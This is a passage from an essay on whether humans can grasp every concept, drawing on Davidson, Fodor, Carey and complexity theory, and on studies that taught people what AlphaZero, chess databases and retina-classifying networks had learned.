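The scaffold argument becomes harder to assess when the aid is an AI system. *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* (Beisbart, 2026) describes AI as a tool that extends what people can know, unless it becomes a knower itself. One of its examples is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 2 has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and a high fraction of these predictions are very accurate, so a biologist has good reason to trust the next one. Beisbart says AlphaFold 2 might give people an understanding of how proteins fold, or might have that understanding itself.

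If an AI system understands a concept and people merely use its answers, they have not acquired the concept themselves, so such a case does not support the view that people can learn any concept.

Boudry and colleagues allow that a group can understand something collectively, as with the discovery of the Higgs boson. But in that case at least one person understands each part and can explain it to the others or check it for them. If an AI system handles one part and no person understands that part, the group has an answer but not a complete explanation of it. A defender of the learnability view could count the machine as a member of the group, but that would make the view true by definition, because people would then "have" every concept that any of their machines had.

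A stricter rule would keep the question open. It would let an aid remember and calculate for people, as mathematics does for physicists, but would require that some person be able to say when the concept applies, use it in new cases and notice when something has gone wrong. An AI tutor would count as a scaffold by that standard, but an AI that only gives correct answers would not. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports that the physicist Mario Krenn thinks computers will probably soon find solutions in physics that physicists cannot understand, which he calls the "dystopia of future science". He also thinks that other tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. Researchers have already tried to teach chess grandmasters some of what a game-playing system had learned.

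### Could anyone recognise an untranslatable concept?

Davidson's paper "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974) argues against the idea that other cultures or beings might think in ways completely unlike ours. A conceptual scheme is the set of concepts through which speakers describe the world. Davidson treats two languages as sharing a scheme if people can translate one into the other. A completely alien scheme would then belong to a language whose sentences are mostly true but that nobody could translate into ours.

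Davidson argues that this description makes no sense. To say that some noises or marks are a language, people must first say what at least some of them are about, which is already translation. Truth raises a similar difficulty. The German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, and Davidson thinks people best understand truth in another language through statements like this one, in which the second half translates the sentence quoted in the first. Without translation, he says, nobody has a clear idea of what it would mean for the alien sentences to be true.

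Davidson then considers a language that people can translate only in part. An interpreter has to assume that the speakers are right about most things, since otherwise the interpreter could not begin to work out what their words mean. Even then, some sentences may still sound odd. The speakers might have a different concept, or only a different belief, and Davidson thinks that nothing could settle which.

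Davidson's argument, if sound, would count against the closure view. If people cannot grasp the true theory of consciousness, then that theory consists of truths that nobody can express in any human language, and his argument implies that the idea of such truths has no content.

Nagel replies in *The View From Nowhere* by imagining people who never develop past a mental age of nine. They speak a language that other people can translate, and they know plenty about the world, but they can never learn Maxwell's equations or understand Gödel's theorem. If they were the only people who existed, electricity would still behave as Maxwell's equations describe, and they still could not understand why. If one of them reasoned as Davidson does, they would wrongly conclude that nothing is beyond their concepts. Nagel adds that there could be beings who stand to us as we stand to these people. Such beings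 could correctly say that there are things we cannot conceive of, and this would be true even if those beings did not exist.

Davidson could object that nobody in Nagel's story has a completely alien scheme, because the language of Nagel's people fits inside ours. He would be right, so the story doesn't refute his claim about complete failures of translation. But the closure view requires only one real concept that human minds cannot form, even if they can form thousands of others.

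It is also unclear which language a concept must be translatable into. The English of 1600 had no way to say "electron", yet nobody concludes that the concept makes no sense, so presumably English has to be allowed to keep growing. "Translatable" then means translatable into some language that people could come to speak, and the two views disagree about whether people could come to speak a language that expresses every concept. Davidson's argument would cover every concept if it worked, but it seems to work only for someone who already accepts the learnability view.

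Davidson is more convincing about how hard it would be to identify such a concept. Nagel's people might see a radio working and realise that somebody knew something they did not, but they could not say what it was. Similarly, researchers can see the effects of Gemma's pattern 7541 but cannot translate it.

### Fodor's puzzle about learning

None of this explains how people acquire new concepts. Jerry Fodor, who thought that every mind is incapable of some thoughts, also argued that nobody learns new basic concepts.

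Rule and Piantadosi explain Fodor's argument with a standard laboratory task. A psychologist shows people various shapes, says which ones are "daxes", and asks them to work out the rule, which is that a dax is anything small or red. People guess a rule, check it against the examples and guess again. But to test the correct rule, a person must already be able to think "small or red". They learn which of their existing thoughts goes with the word. Fodor concluded in 1975 that experiments on concept learning really show people forming beliefs with concepts they already had.

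This seems harmless for "small or red", which people can put together from simpler concepts. But in 1981 Fodor argued that most concepts with their own word, such as "dog", are not made of simpler concepts, because every attempt to define them had failed. If people can neither build these concepts nor learn them by testing guesses, the concepts must be innate. Fodor accepted that this includes the concept of a carburettor, which on his account stays unused in the mind until some experience triggers it. He wrote that he did not expect readers to be convinced and was not convinced himself.

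If Fodor is right, humans have a fixed stock of basic concepts and cannot grasp any concept that they can't build from it. That would strongly support the closure view.

In *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (2014), the psychologist Susan Carey rejects two of his premises: that all learning consists of testing guesses, and that every new concept is a logical combination of old ones. One of her examples is the indigo bunting, which migrates by the stars. A nestling watches the night sky turn, finds the point it turns around, and stores the pattern of stars there as north. When researchers made an artificial sky in a planetarium turn around a different point, the birds later steered by that point instead. The birds have a mechanism that produces a new representation when it gets the right input, rather than choosing from a list of possible norths.

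Carey agrees that a bird's sense of north is not much of a concept, but she thinks people form concepts of animals and tools almost as easily. Someone who sees a kangaroo for the first time sets up a new concept, roughly "the same kind of animal as that one", and fills in the details later. This is easy because people already have a place in their thinking for kinds of animal. Number is a harder case, because she thinks children have to build a place for it in their thinking as well as the concept itself.

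### How children learn number

Carey argues that infants have nothing that represents exact numbers above three or four. They can keep track of up to three objects by holding one mental symbol for each, but they have no symbol for "three" itself. They also have an approximate sense of quantity that depends on ratios, so they can distinguish 10 from 20 but not 10 from 11. Toddlers then learn words such as "a", "some" and "all", which mark rough differences in quantity but can't express "exactly seven".

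Shortly after their second birthday, middle-class American children learn to recite "one, two, three, four" while pointing at things. Carey says that at this stage the words mean no more to them than "a, b, c, d". The words are placeholders, symbols whose only meaning is their order in the list.

Children then learn the meanings of the first few number words one at a time. They start with "one" and treat all the other number words as if they meant "some". Seven to nine months later they learn "two", and after that "three" and sometimes "four". Carey suggests that a child stores a mental model of one thing, of two things and so on, and uses a number word whenever the objects in view match that word's model one for one. A child at the "two" stage can hand over two toys but not reliably five, even if the child can recite the list well past five. The same child comes out at the same stage on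 different tests, so this failure probably has little to do with how hard any one test is.

The main step comes at about age three and a half. A child who knows "three" counts three toys and ends on the word "three", which the child already uses for a group of that size. The child notices the match, at least implicitly, and begins to line up the order of the words with the sizes of the groups. Going from two toys to three means adding one toy and moving one word along the list. The child then generalises that for any word on the list, the next word means one more. "Seven" now has an exact meaning, although the child never had a mental model of seven things.

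Carey calls this process bootstrapping. It continues for years, since children still have to learn that there is no highest number, and many do not understand fractions until late in elementary school or beyond. Carey (2011), in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, points out that bootstrapping needs symbols outside the head, so young babies cannot do it. She also cites studies of adults without counting words, including the Pirahã of the Amazon and deaf people who grew up without a shared sign language. The researchers found no sign that these adults represented exact large numbers. If the alien anthropologists had met only such people, they might have concluded that humans are closed to the number seven.

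### Are the new concepts really new?

Georges Rey defends Fodor by distinguishing possessing a concept from being able to use it now. On his view, the child possessed the concept of seven from the start, and bootstrapping only made it usable. Carey answers that this use of "possess" is empty, because it makes every concept anyone acquires innate by definition. Her reply seems right, but it barely weakens the closure view. Rey asks whether there is a limit to the concepts humans can learn, and a learning process that produces new concepts can still have such a limit.

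A 2012 computer model by Piantadosi and colleagues supports a different objection. They gave the model the concepts of one, two, three and four, the order of the counting words and some general logical operations. It searched more than 11,000 combinations and found the rule for counting, passing through stages similar to a child's. So a learner could, in principle, get to exact numbers by combining concepts it already had, as Fodor said. Carey accepts this but sees no evidence that toddlers have the logical operations the researchers built in.

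Spelke (2011, *Quinian bootstrapping or Fodorian combination?*) doubts Carey's account of number. Margolis and Laurence (2011, *Beyond the building blocks model*) agree with Carey that people can learn new basic concepts but say that bootstrapping is only one way to do so.

The more serious objection to the learnability view is that number is a concept people did learn. Toddlers also have help from adults who already understand counting. History is better evidence, because the first people to use a new kind of number had nobody to teach them. In *Bootstrapping & the origin of concepts*, Carey (2004) notes that mathematicians began with the positive whole numbers and only later accepted zero, fractions, negative numbers and irrational numbers such as pi. But these are also concepts people managed to learn, and the list would leave out any concept that everyone who tried failed to learn.

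Carey's account also suggests that to learn a hard concept, a person needs a set of linked symbols, some partial meanings to start from, and a likeness between the symbols and something familiar. The new words that Hewitt and colleagues want to coin for machine concepts would start out as placeholders, much like "seven" for a two-year-old, and coining them would be easier than learning what they mean. If a concept resembled nothing that a person could notice, bootstrapping might never begin. Carey observes that many people never acquire some difficult concepts despite years of schooling.

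Rule and Piantadosi think the argument over new basic concepts overlooks how people actually extend their thinking. If human thought is already universal, no concept can add to what it could express with unlimited resources. But a mind with little memory can still gain a lot in practice by chunking, which means naming a combination of ideas and then treating it as a single idea. They imagine a mind that can combine at most five symbols at once, so it cannot form a thought that needs six. If it first combines the six symbols into two named chunks of three, the thought needs only two symbols. By building chunks out of chunks, such a mind could form concepts that were far too large for it at the start. This works only if the concept breaks into pieces small enough to learn separately.

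## Is a concept too large for us the same as one we cannot form?

McGinn imagines beings who cannot think of gaps inside a lump of matter. They lack one simple idea, and more memory would not give it to them. People can also fail to understand something because it is too large to take in. That looks like a different kind of limit, because more memory or time would help. But if a concept were large enough, nobody would ever have enough of either, and people would be no better off than McGinn's beings.

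### Rules with and without a pattern

Suppose we describe objects by answering yes-or-no questions about them, such as "Is it red?" and "Is it large?". A concept is then a rule that sorts every possible set of answers into members and non-members. Three questions allow 8 sets of answers, and each further question doubles the number, so 20 questions allow 1,048,576. If the rule has no pattern, it can only be stated as a table with an entry for each set. A person who memorised one entry a second, without sleep, would need about 12 days to learn the table for 20 questions. The table for 40 questions has more than a trillion entries and would take about 35,000 years.

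Under the parity rule, an object is a member if its number of "yes" answers is even. The table for this rule is just as big, but that one sentence replaces it, whether there are 40 questions or 4,000.

The description length of a rule is the length of the shortest complete statement of it. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) uses the standard mathematical version, Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that gives the right output for every input. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, because a program can begin with a translator from another language. No general method can find the shortest program, so people who fail to shorten a description often cannot tell whether a shorter one exists.

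Almost all rules have no pattern. The table for 20 questions is a string of 1,048,576 yeses and noes, and every possible string is a different rule. Shortening a description by one symbol halves the number of possible descriptions. Fewer than one rule in 500 therefore has a description at least ten symbols shorter than its table.

This does not mean that machines know many things people cannot learn. In a table without a pattern, no entry can be predicted from the others, so a machine would also have to see every entry to learn the table. A neural network that does well on cases outside its training data must have learned some regularity, although a description of that regularity could still be far too long for a person to learn.

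One good reason to think of understanding as a form of compression is that someone who notices that a long table follows parity can throw the table away and fill in entries they have never seen. Rao uses this idea to show that any explanation simpler than an AI system must disagree with it on some inputs. If the two agreed everywhere, the explanation would be a shorter program for the same job, and the system would have been that simple too. But "simpler" here means simpler than the shortest program that does what the system does, and a network may be much bigger than that program. A network with a million adjustable numbers might compute only parity, and then one sentence would explain it exactly. Rao also shows that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to be accurate for some inputs.

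A rule can be short and still be hard to use. People looking at 20 yes-or-no answers cannot see at a glance whether the number of yeses is even. Changing any one answer changes the result, so someone who has checked 19 still cannot tell if the last could be yes or no. They have to work through the list, switching between "even so far" and "odd so far" at each yes.

A rule can be too long to learn, or short but impossible to see at a glance. Neither case is closure in McGinn's sense, because the only obstacle to memorising the table for 40 questions is time, which Vlerick and Boudry exclude, and anyone who can count can learn parity.

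### Which rules people find hard

In 1961 the psychologists Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins studied how people learn rules that pick out four of the eight possible objects with three yes-or-no features. These rules fall into six types. The easiest type depends on one feature, such as "the large ones", and the hardest is parity, which depends on whether an object has an odd or even number of the features.

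Feldman's *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000) explained the order of difficulty by description length. Feldman wrote each rule using only "and", "or" and "not", shortened it as far as he could, and counted the mentions of features. For example, "large and red, or large and not red" shortens to "large", which has length 1. "Large and red, or not large and not red" cannot be shortened below four mentions. The six types have lengths of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which matches the order in which people find them difficult.

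Feldman then tested 41 types of rule, with three or four features, on 215 people. For 10 to 20 seconds, they saw drawings of amoebas sorted into members and non-members of an invented species, and then they classified each amoeba themselves. They did worse when the rule was longer and better when the smaller group was labelled as the species. Together these two factors explained about half of the variation in scores, and Feldman suspects that unknown strategies account for much of the rest. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, found that description length also predicted how well people learned categories defined on two dimensions, including very irregular ones.

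In *The logic of human learning*, Chater (2000) calls Feldman's result important but asks how far it extends beyond such simple logical rules. Even for these rules, compression may not fully explain how people learn. According to *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning*, most theories of the time held that people store the examples they meet rather than summarise them.

Feldman's measure also depends on which words a rule may use. With only "and", "or" and "not", parity has length 10 for three features, and the same construction gives a length of 448 for 20 features. A learner who has the concept of an even number can state the rule in one sentence. A learner without it might conclude that the rule is too big to learn, when the problem is the missing concept. Translating between the two vocabularies adds only a fixed length, which looks small in the mathematics, but a child needs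 years to learn to count.

### The human window

The computer scientist Donald Michie found a real example of a huge table in chess. In the 1970s Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories worked out the best move in each of the roughly 4 million positions with a king and queen against a king and rook. The side with the queen can nearly always win, and chess masters can ordinarily do so against any human opponent. At a 1977 conference in Toronto, the International Masters Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day played with the queen and repeatedly failed to win against the table's defence. They wanted to know the key ideas behind the defence, but the program contained only positions and moves.

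van Emden and Vellino, in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, describe this as a trade-off between storage and calculation. Thompson's program stores everything and calculates almost nothing. At the opposite extreme, a tiny program stores only the rules of chess and works through every line of play to the end. Anyone can check that such a program is correct, but nobody can carry it out in their head, because short-term memory gives out after a few moves. In Michie's terms, the searching program is intelligible to people but not executable by them. The table is executable, since a person could look up moves as in a telephone directory, but not intelligible.

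Other programs lie between these extremes. One might store rules that recommend a move for a whole class of positions. Another might divide the ending into stages, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board, and search only as far as the end of each stage. Such programs are both intelligible and executable, and Michie called the range where these properties overlap the human window. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) attributes the window to biological limits on the brain's storage and computation.

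van Emden and Vellino argue that programs in the middle would also be the cheapest to run, if computers came in every combination of speed and memory at a fair price. This suggests that an efficient machine would use something like ideas and goals, if only to save money. But the best balance depends on what storage costs relative to calculation, and that is very different for a computer and a brain. An efficient program could therefore still lie outside the human window, and some tasks may have no human window at all.

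Programs outside the window are also hard to supervise. In the 1970s the Hoogovens steel company put a computer in charge of a rolling mill and kept the operators to override the computer when necessary. The operators could not make sense of what the mill was doing. At first they were tempted to intervene when it was running well, and after they learned to leave it alone, they failed to intervene when they should have.

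In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues tested a version of Michie's idea on people. They disguised noughts and crosses as a game about capturing islands, and had a program learn rules for winning. Half of 58 online participants saw explanations based on these rules, and the other half practised without them. The rule for winning in two moves is to make two lines that each need one more mark, while leaving the opponent with no such line. People who saw this rule explained did better than those who practised without explanations. The rule for winning in three moves is much longer, and people did worse after seeing it explained than they had before.

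The explanations made no clear difference in a small group of students, or in earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses. The participants had less than an hour, so the result shows that a long rule can overwhelm a beginner, but not what anyone could learn in a year. Ai and colleagues suggest teaching complex rules in smaller pieces. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) builds on this work and conjectures that an explanation does harm when learning it requires a search too large for working memory.

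### Yampolskiy's incomprehensibility thesis

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks advanced AI will permanently exceed what people can follow. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he argues that some decisions of such systems have no fully accurate explanation that a human could completely understand. His example is a network that uses a hundred facts about each applicant to decide who gets a mortgage. A list of all hundred facts and their weights would be no use to anyone, but an explanation that included only the two most important facts would be inaccurate, because the other 98 also counted.

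Yampolskiy supports this by pointing out that some strings cannot be compressed into a shorter description. But he does not show that an AI system's decisions are like those strings, and a system that generalises well must have found some pattern. His standard of complete accuracy is also very strict, since a chess master can understand an ending without being able to reproduce every entry in Thompson's table.

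His other main argument relies on IQ. Universities use entrance exams, which he treats as indirect IQ tests, because students need a certain level of ability to follow a course. He infers that every concept requires some minimum intelligence, and predicts a barrier at concepts that need an IQ above 250, since nobody has scored that high.

IQ is the wrong measure of which concepts people can learn. An IQ score compares a person with other people, usually on a scale where the average is 100 and one standard deviation is 15 points. A score of 250 would be ten standard deviations above the average, so rare that the scale predicts no cases among everyone who has ever lived. The absence of such scores therefore results from how the scale works and is not evidence about which concepts people can learn. Nobody has measured the IQ that a concept requires, either. Entrance exams predict who will keep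 up with a course in the time available and with the usual teaching, not who could ever learn the subject.

Yampolskiy's better argument is about memory. He notes that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory, while a machine might hold a trillion. He says that people will not understand some of a superintelligent system's explanations because in practice they are not in the same class of machine, "even if theoretically, given infinite time, they are". Given that concession, his thesis is about size and not about closure in McGinn's sense.

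### A concept with no shorter version

The hardest case for the learnability view comes from the comments on *AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong. EHeller argued that writing things down makes up for poor memory, and that understanding is not the same as remembering, since people can understand *Moby-Dick* without being able to recite it. The_Duck replied that there might be a useful concept that takes 100,000 pages to write down, with no useful shorter version, and that nobody could understand any page of it without holding most of the others in mind.

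The comparison with *Moby-Dick* does not answer this, because a reader keeps a summary of the novel in mind, and The_Duck's concept has no summary. Working memory is even smaller than Yampolskiy says. Matuschak's *Span of working memory* reports that more recent estimates are closer to four items, and that people who seem to hold more are probably combining items into chunks.

Chunking can help a great deal, though. *One Minute Every Moment* compares chunks to the codewords computers use to compress files. Memory experts who practise with numbers get better at remembering numbers but not other things, which suggests that they have learned better codes rather than gained more working memory. Chunking works even if a concept has no shorter version, because the full definitions stay in long-term memory. Someone who read a page every two minutes, eight hours a day, would finish all 100,000 pages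 in about 14 months.

The obstacle is that the pages depend on each other, though this may be less serious than it sounds. Parity, which is whether the number of yeses is even or odd, depends on every answer, but a person can work it out for the first ten answers, remember one word, and go on to the next ten. The_Duck's concept has to be one that nobody can split this way, because no short result from one part is enough for working on the rest.

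If people can split the concept among themselves, how much this helps depends on how many pages they must compare at once. There are about 5 billion pairs of pages. At a minute per comparison, one person would need 9,500 years without rest, but a million people could finish in less than four days. Comparing every group of three pages would take the million people about 300 years, and every group of four about 8 million years. Someone would also have to combine the results, and The_Duck's concept cannot be summarised in a form that person could use.

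A third commenter, Armok_GoB, suggested that an immortal person, or a long line of successors, could work through anything with a planet's worth of paper and pencils, but that doing so is not the same as understanding it. That seems right, because a person who did all of Gemma's multiplications by hand would still not know what pattern 7541 stands for.

Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, argues that adding people does not remove every limit. He claims that either human thought is not computation, or any person or finite group of people has a blind spot about any program that accurately simulates them. This limits how well a group can understand itself, but it does not show that a group could never understand some other system.

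A concept too large for people to grasp would in practice be closed to them if they could not shorten it, divide it into parts that somebody could learn and check, or make do with an approximation. Approximations are often good enough, but not always. For example, if a concept depends on parity, meaning whether the number of yes answers to a set of questions is odd or even, a rule that ignores just one question is right only half the time.

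Whether this would also be closure in McGinn's sense depends on the obstacle. A shortage of time would not count. But working memory is part of how the mind works, so a concept that people had to hold in mind all at once would be closed to the bare brain. It would be closed to people with scaffolds only if no notation, machine or new idea could make up for the missing memory. That is very hard to establish, because there is no general way to show that a concept has no shorter version. For example, a person who had the parity table for 40 questions, but no idea of an even number, would have good reason to think the table was too big to understand.

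## What happened when people were taught what machines know?

In 1984 and 1985 John Roycroft, a British specialist in chess endings, tried to master the ending of king and two bishops against king and knight, which nobody yet knew how to win reliably. Since the nineteenth century, chess books had taught that the knight's side could usually draw by reaching a fortress that Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published in 1851. Kenneth Thompson then used a computer to build a database of the result of every position, some 250 million in all. It showed that the bishops usually win, although the win can take as many as 66 moves.

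Roycroft first studied in private and then played ten test positions. He won eight, but the shortest possible wins would have taken only 38% as many moves as he used. At that rate, he would need about 130 moves for a win that the database finishes in 50. He then got unlimited access to the database. In his next test, he won seven positions, abandoned two and lost one through an error of execution. His efficiency had risen from 38% to 51.4%, at which the same win would take him about 97 moves.

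Nobody could memorise 250 million positions, so Roycroft invented concepts, such as the "box", to organise them. He still found some of the database's moves mysterious. He played an easier ending flawlessly, which suggests that his difficulty came from this ending rather than a lack of ability. But he was only one person, and the difference between seven and eight wins out of ten is too small to mean much.

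Roycroft may have missed an idea that connects the mysterious moves, or there may be no such idea, and each move is best only because of how a long calculation turns out. In the second case, he did not fail to learn a concept. The database cannot settle the question because it stores moves without reasons, which is why it falls outside Michie's human window.

Matej Guid and colleagues at the University of Ljubljana later tried to turn a table of this kind into rules for teaching checkmate with a bishop and knight against a bare king. Their program learned rules from examples, picked out positions that the rules got wrong, and showed them to a chess expert. The expert explained why the correct answer was right, and the program's next rules had to be consistent with that explanation. This produced a series of goals that a player can pursue by looking only a few moves ahead. Unlike Roycroft,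 Guid's team had an expert who could supply most of the concepts, because people had known how to win this ending long before computers.

### Lessons from AlphaZero

A neural network is a better place to look for new concepts than a table because the network cannot store every position and has to generalise. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess only by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its network for concepts that people lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

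AlphaZero chooses a move by combining its network with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the search's best continuation with a worse one. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, and looked for a direction along which the best continuation scored at least as high as the worse one at every step, using as few activations as possible. For plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the comparison. They treated each direction as a candidate concept and used other positions that passed the same test as examples for teaching it.

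Many candidates were useless because they applied to only one position or matched something people already knew. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues tried to teach each one to an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved partway through training. They chose a version that agreed with the finished AlphaZero on fewer than a fifth of a concept's examples, trained it on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. Training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games instead led to much less improvement. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

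They also filtered for novelty. They fed the network positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games, and worked out which directions in its activations each set of games used. In one late layer, the human games used 7,857 independent directions and AlphaZero's games used 8,269, about 5% more. A candidate counted as new if they could rebuild it more accurately from AlphaZero's directions than from the human ones, however many directions they allowed. This removed 27.1% of the candidates that had passed the teaching filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would get through the teaching filter and 17 or 18 through both.

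The novelty test compares games rather than players' knowledge. A grandmaster might understand an idea but never use it, because it looks too risky or opponents never allow it. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a newly found concept may be closely related to known ones, such as giving up material for a long-term advantage. They argue that it can still be new if it involves using known ideas in situations where people would not think to use them.

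In one example, the grandmaster moved the bishop straight to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where a black pawn could attack it by advancing to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The detour draws the pawn forward, which weakens the black king, though it looks like a waste of time. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on its original square.

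The four grandmasters were among the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players, and all held or had held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They tried one set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried a new set on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move.

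| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the teaching and 24 of 51 after it, a rise from 25% to 47%. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that error is too small to be consistent with their own counts. Players improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Any set of whole-number changes with this pattern and average has a standard error of at least about 0.3. The gain is still more than twice that minimum, so it is probably real, but it is less certain than the paper suggests.

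It is also unclear what the players learned, because the study had no comparison group that solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions in between. Schut and colleagues point out that the solutions may have prompted the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves, although they think that players this experienced do so anyway. For comparison, they had also trained the AI learner on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They could have made a similar comparison with people by showing some grandmasters strong AlphaZero moves unrelated to the concepts in the test.

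The lack of any gain on five concepts is not evidence that grandmasters cannot learn them. Suppose studying doubles a player's chance of solving each puzzle, from one in four to one in two, on every concept. With four puzzles before studying and four after, the player's score would still fail to rise about a third of the time by chance. In the study it failed to rise on 5 of the 13 concepts, about as many as chance would produce if the players had learned all of them equally well.

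The filters make the study even less useful as a test of closure. Schut and colleagues wanted concepts worth teaching, so they kept only those that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from a few examples. Most of what they discarded was probably noise or familiar chess. But if AlphaZero had a concept that nobody could learn from examples, the filters would tend to remove it before any grandmaster saw it.

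Nobody had to describe the concepts, either. Schut and colleagues describe some of them, but warn that the descriptions may miss much of the content and that it may not be clear what two puzzles for the same concept have in common. One grandmaster went from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4 on the concept in the bishop example, and called one of its ideas useful but "not natural". The grandmasters showed only that they could sometimes find the right move in a new position. A person who fully understood a concept could also say when it applies and notice when someone misused it.

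Go provides looser evidence, but from far more people. Schut and colleagues' main example of knowledge that only machines have is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, and the champion Lee Sedol. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes at length an interview in which David Silver of the AlphaGo team explains why the move shocked people. Players learn from childhood to play a "shoulder hit" only on the third or fourth line from the edge, and AlphaGo played one on the fifth. Silver says that players now consider the move reasonable and that it has become part of Go knowledge.

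Silver also describes AlphaGo Zero, a later version that trained for 40 days, starting without human games. It rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had developed over thousands of years, then dropped some of them for new ones. Silver says professionals studied the new sequences, which are now normal in top competition. A player could memorise a sequence without understanding it, but opponents can deviate from it, so a professional who plays it for years needs some idea of how to respond. Nobody selected these sequences for being easy to teach, although players presumably adopted the ones they could make sense of.

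### Rules that people can follow but not find

Michie also set a standard for machines as teachers, which *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) describes. Weak machine learning only improves a program's own performance. Strong machine learning also expresses what the program has learned in symbols that people can read. Ultra-strong machine learning makes people measurably better at the task than studying examples alone does.

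In 2018 Stephen Muggleton and colleagues tested whether a program called Metagol was an ultra-strong learner in this sense. Participants who studied examples of a relation could not work out the rule, but they could apply it correctly when they saw the version Metagol had written from examples. The researchers concluded that some concepts are hard for people to discover but easy to understand once somebody states them.

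This is a problem for any argument that a concept is beyond human grasp because it baffles people. People who failed with the examples alone needed only a clear statement of the rule, though an observer might have decided that the relation was beyond them. However, Metagol's rule was a logical definition that combined simpler relations people already understood. The experiment does not show what happens when a machine's concept has no such definition, or has one that is too long to follow. Ai and colleagues found that explaining a long rule could leave beginners worse off than before.

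In another experiment, Muggleton and colleagues found that people's understanding of a program depended on how complicated it was and on whether it contained invented terms without meaningful names. The new words that Hewitt and colleagues want to coin for machine concepts would start out as such terms, so people would need to be taught what they mean.

*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* then tests whether a language model can write the explanations, since a human expert would otherwise have to write new ones for every subject. The explanations were meant to teach people to choose the most informative thing to check next. For example, a person looking for one faulty part in a row of eight can test the middle, then the middle of the half that contains the fault, and so on. This takes three tests, while checking the parts one by one can take seven.

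Participants trained on electrical circuits with no explanations, automatically generated explanations, or short explanations by an expert. The researchers then tested them in two other subjects with the same underlying structure, and concluded that explanations from language models are not yet good enough to teach this strategy. People already understand the strategy well enough to write it down, so the teaching was the weak point. If people failed to learn an unknown concept from an AI teacher, researchers would have to rule out poor teaching as the cause.

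### Telling men from women by the retina

Eye doctors routinely photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, but they cannot tell from the photograph whether the patient is a man or a woman. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* cites tests in which ophthalmologists did no better than chance. It also lists a neural network, trained on 1,779,020 images, that scored an AUC of 0.97. Given one randomly chosen photograph from a man and one from a woman, the network ranks the two correctly 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

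Researchers set out to discover what the network had detected in the photographs that specialists had missed, and to teach it. In one such study, whose summary Bownds (2023) reproduces, the team used a network to come up with 14 hypotheses about how male and female retinas differ. Nine held up in a first test, and five of those held up again on new photographs. In male eyes, the blood vessels are longer, have more branches and branching points, and cover more of the retina's upper quadrant on the side nearest the temple. The area around the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, is also darker.

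The team then trained 26 ophthalmologists to look for these features. Before training, the doctors did no better than chance and no better than 31 people without medical expertise. Training improved their performance with an effect size of 2.63, which is large compared with the differences between doctors. The effect size does not measure how close they came to the network's accuracy, because even a small rise in accuracy can produce a large effect size if everyone improves by a similar amount.

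Doctors had looked at retinas for their whole careers without learning to tell a patient's sex from them, yet a short list of features was enough to teach them. They normally know the patient's sex already, so they had never had a reason to practise guessing it and checking their answers. The network trained on so many photographs that a person looking at one every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need about 620 days to see them all.

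But they probably didn't learn a new concept. "More branches" and "darker" are ordinary ideas, and only their link to sex was new. Such ideas may not account for everything the network uses. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes a formula based on measurements that doctors already had names for, such as the angles of the vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colour around it. The formula reached an AUC of about 0.78 in young adults. Networks have reached 0.93 and 0.97 on other groups of people, so the comparison is rough, but the networks probably use more than these measurements.

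The rest of the difference might come from measurements that nobody has tried, from many slight differences that are useful only in combination, or from a pattern that no one can describe. The team that trained the ophthalmologists could teach only hypotheses that people could state, so it tested only those. Like Schut and colleagues' filters, this left out whatever was hardest to teach.

### Practising in four dimensions

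Boudry and colleagues doubt that even mathematicians can picture a tesseract, the four-dimensional cube. Psychologists have tested whether practice helps. Ogmen, Shibata and Yazdanbakhsh review four such studies in *Perception, Cognition, and Action in Hyperspaces* (2020). All four reported success, but Ogmen and colleagues explain why it is hard to know what the participants had learned.

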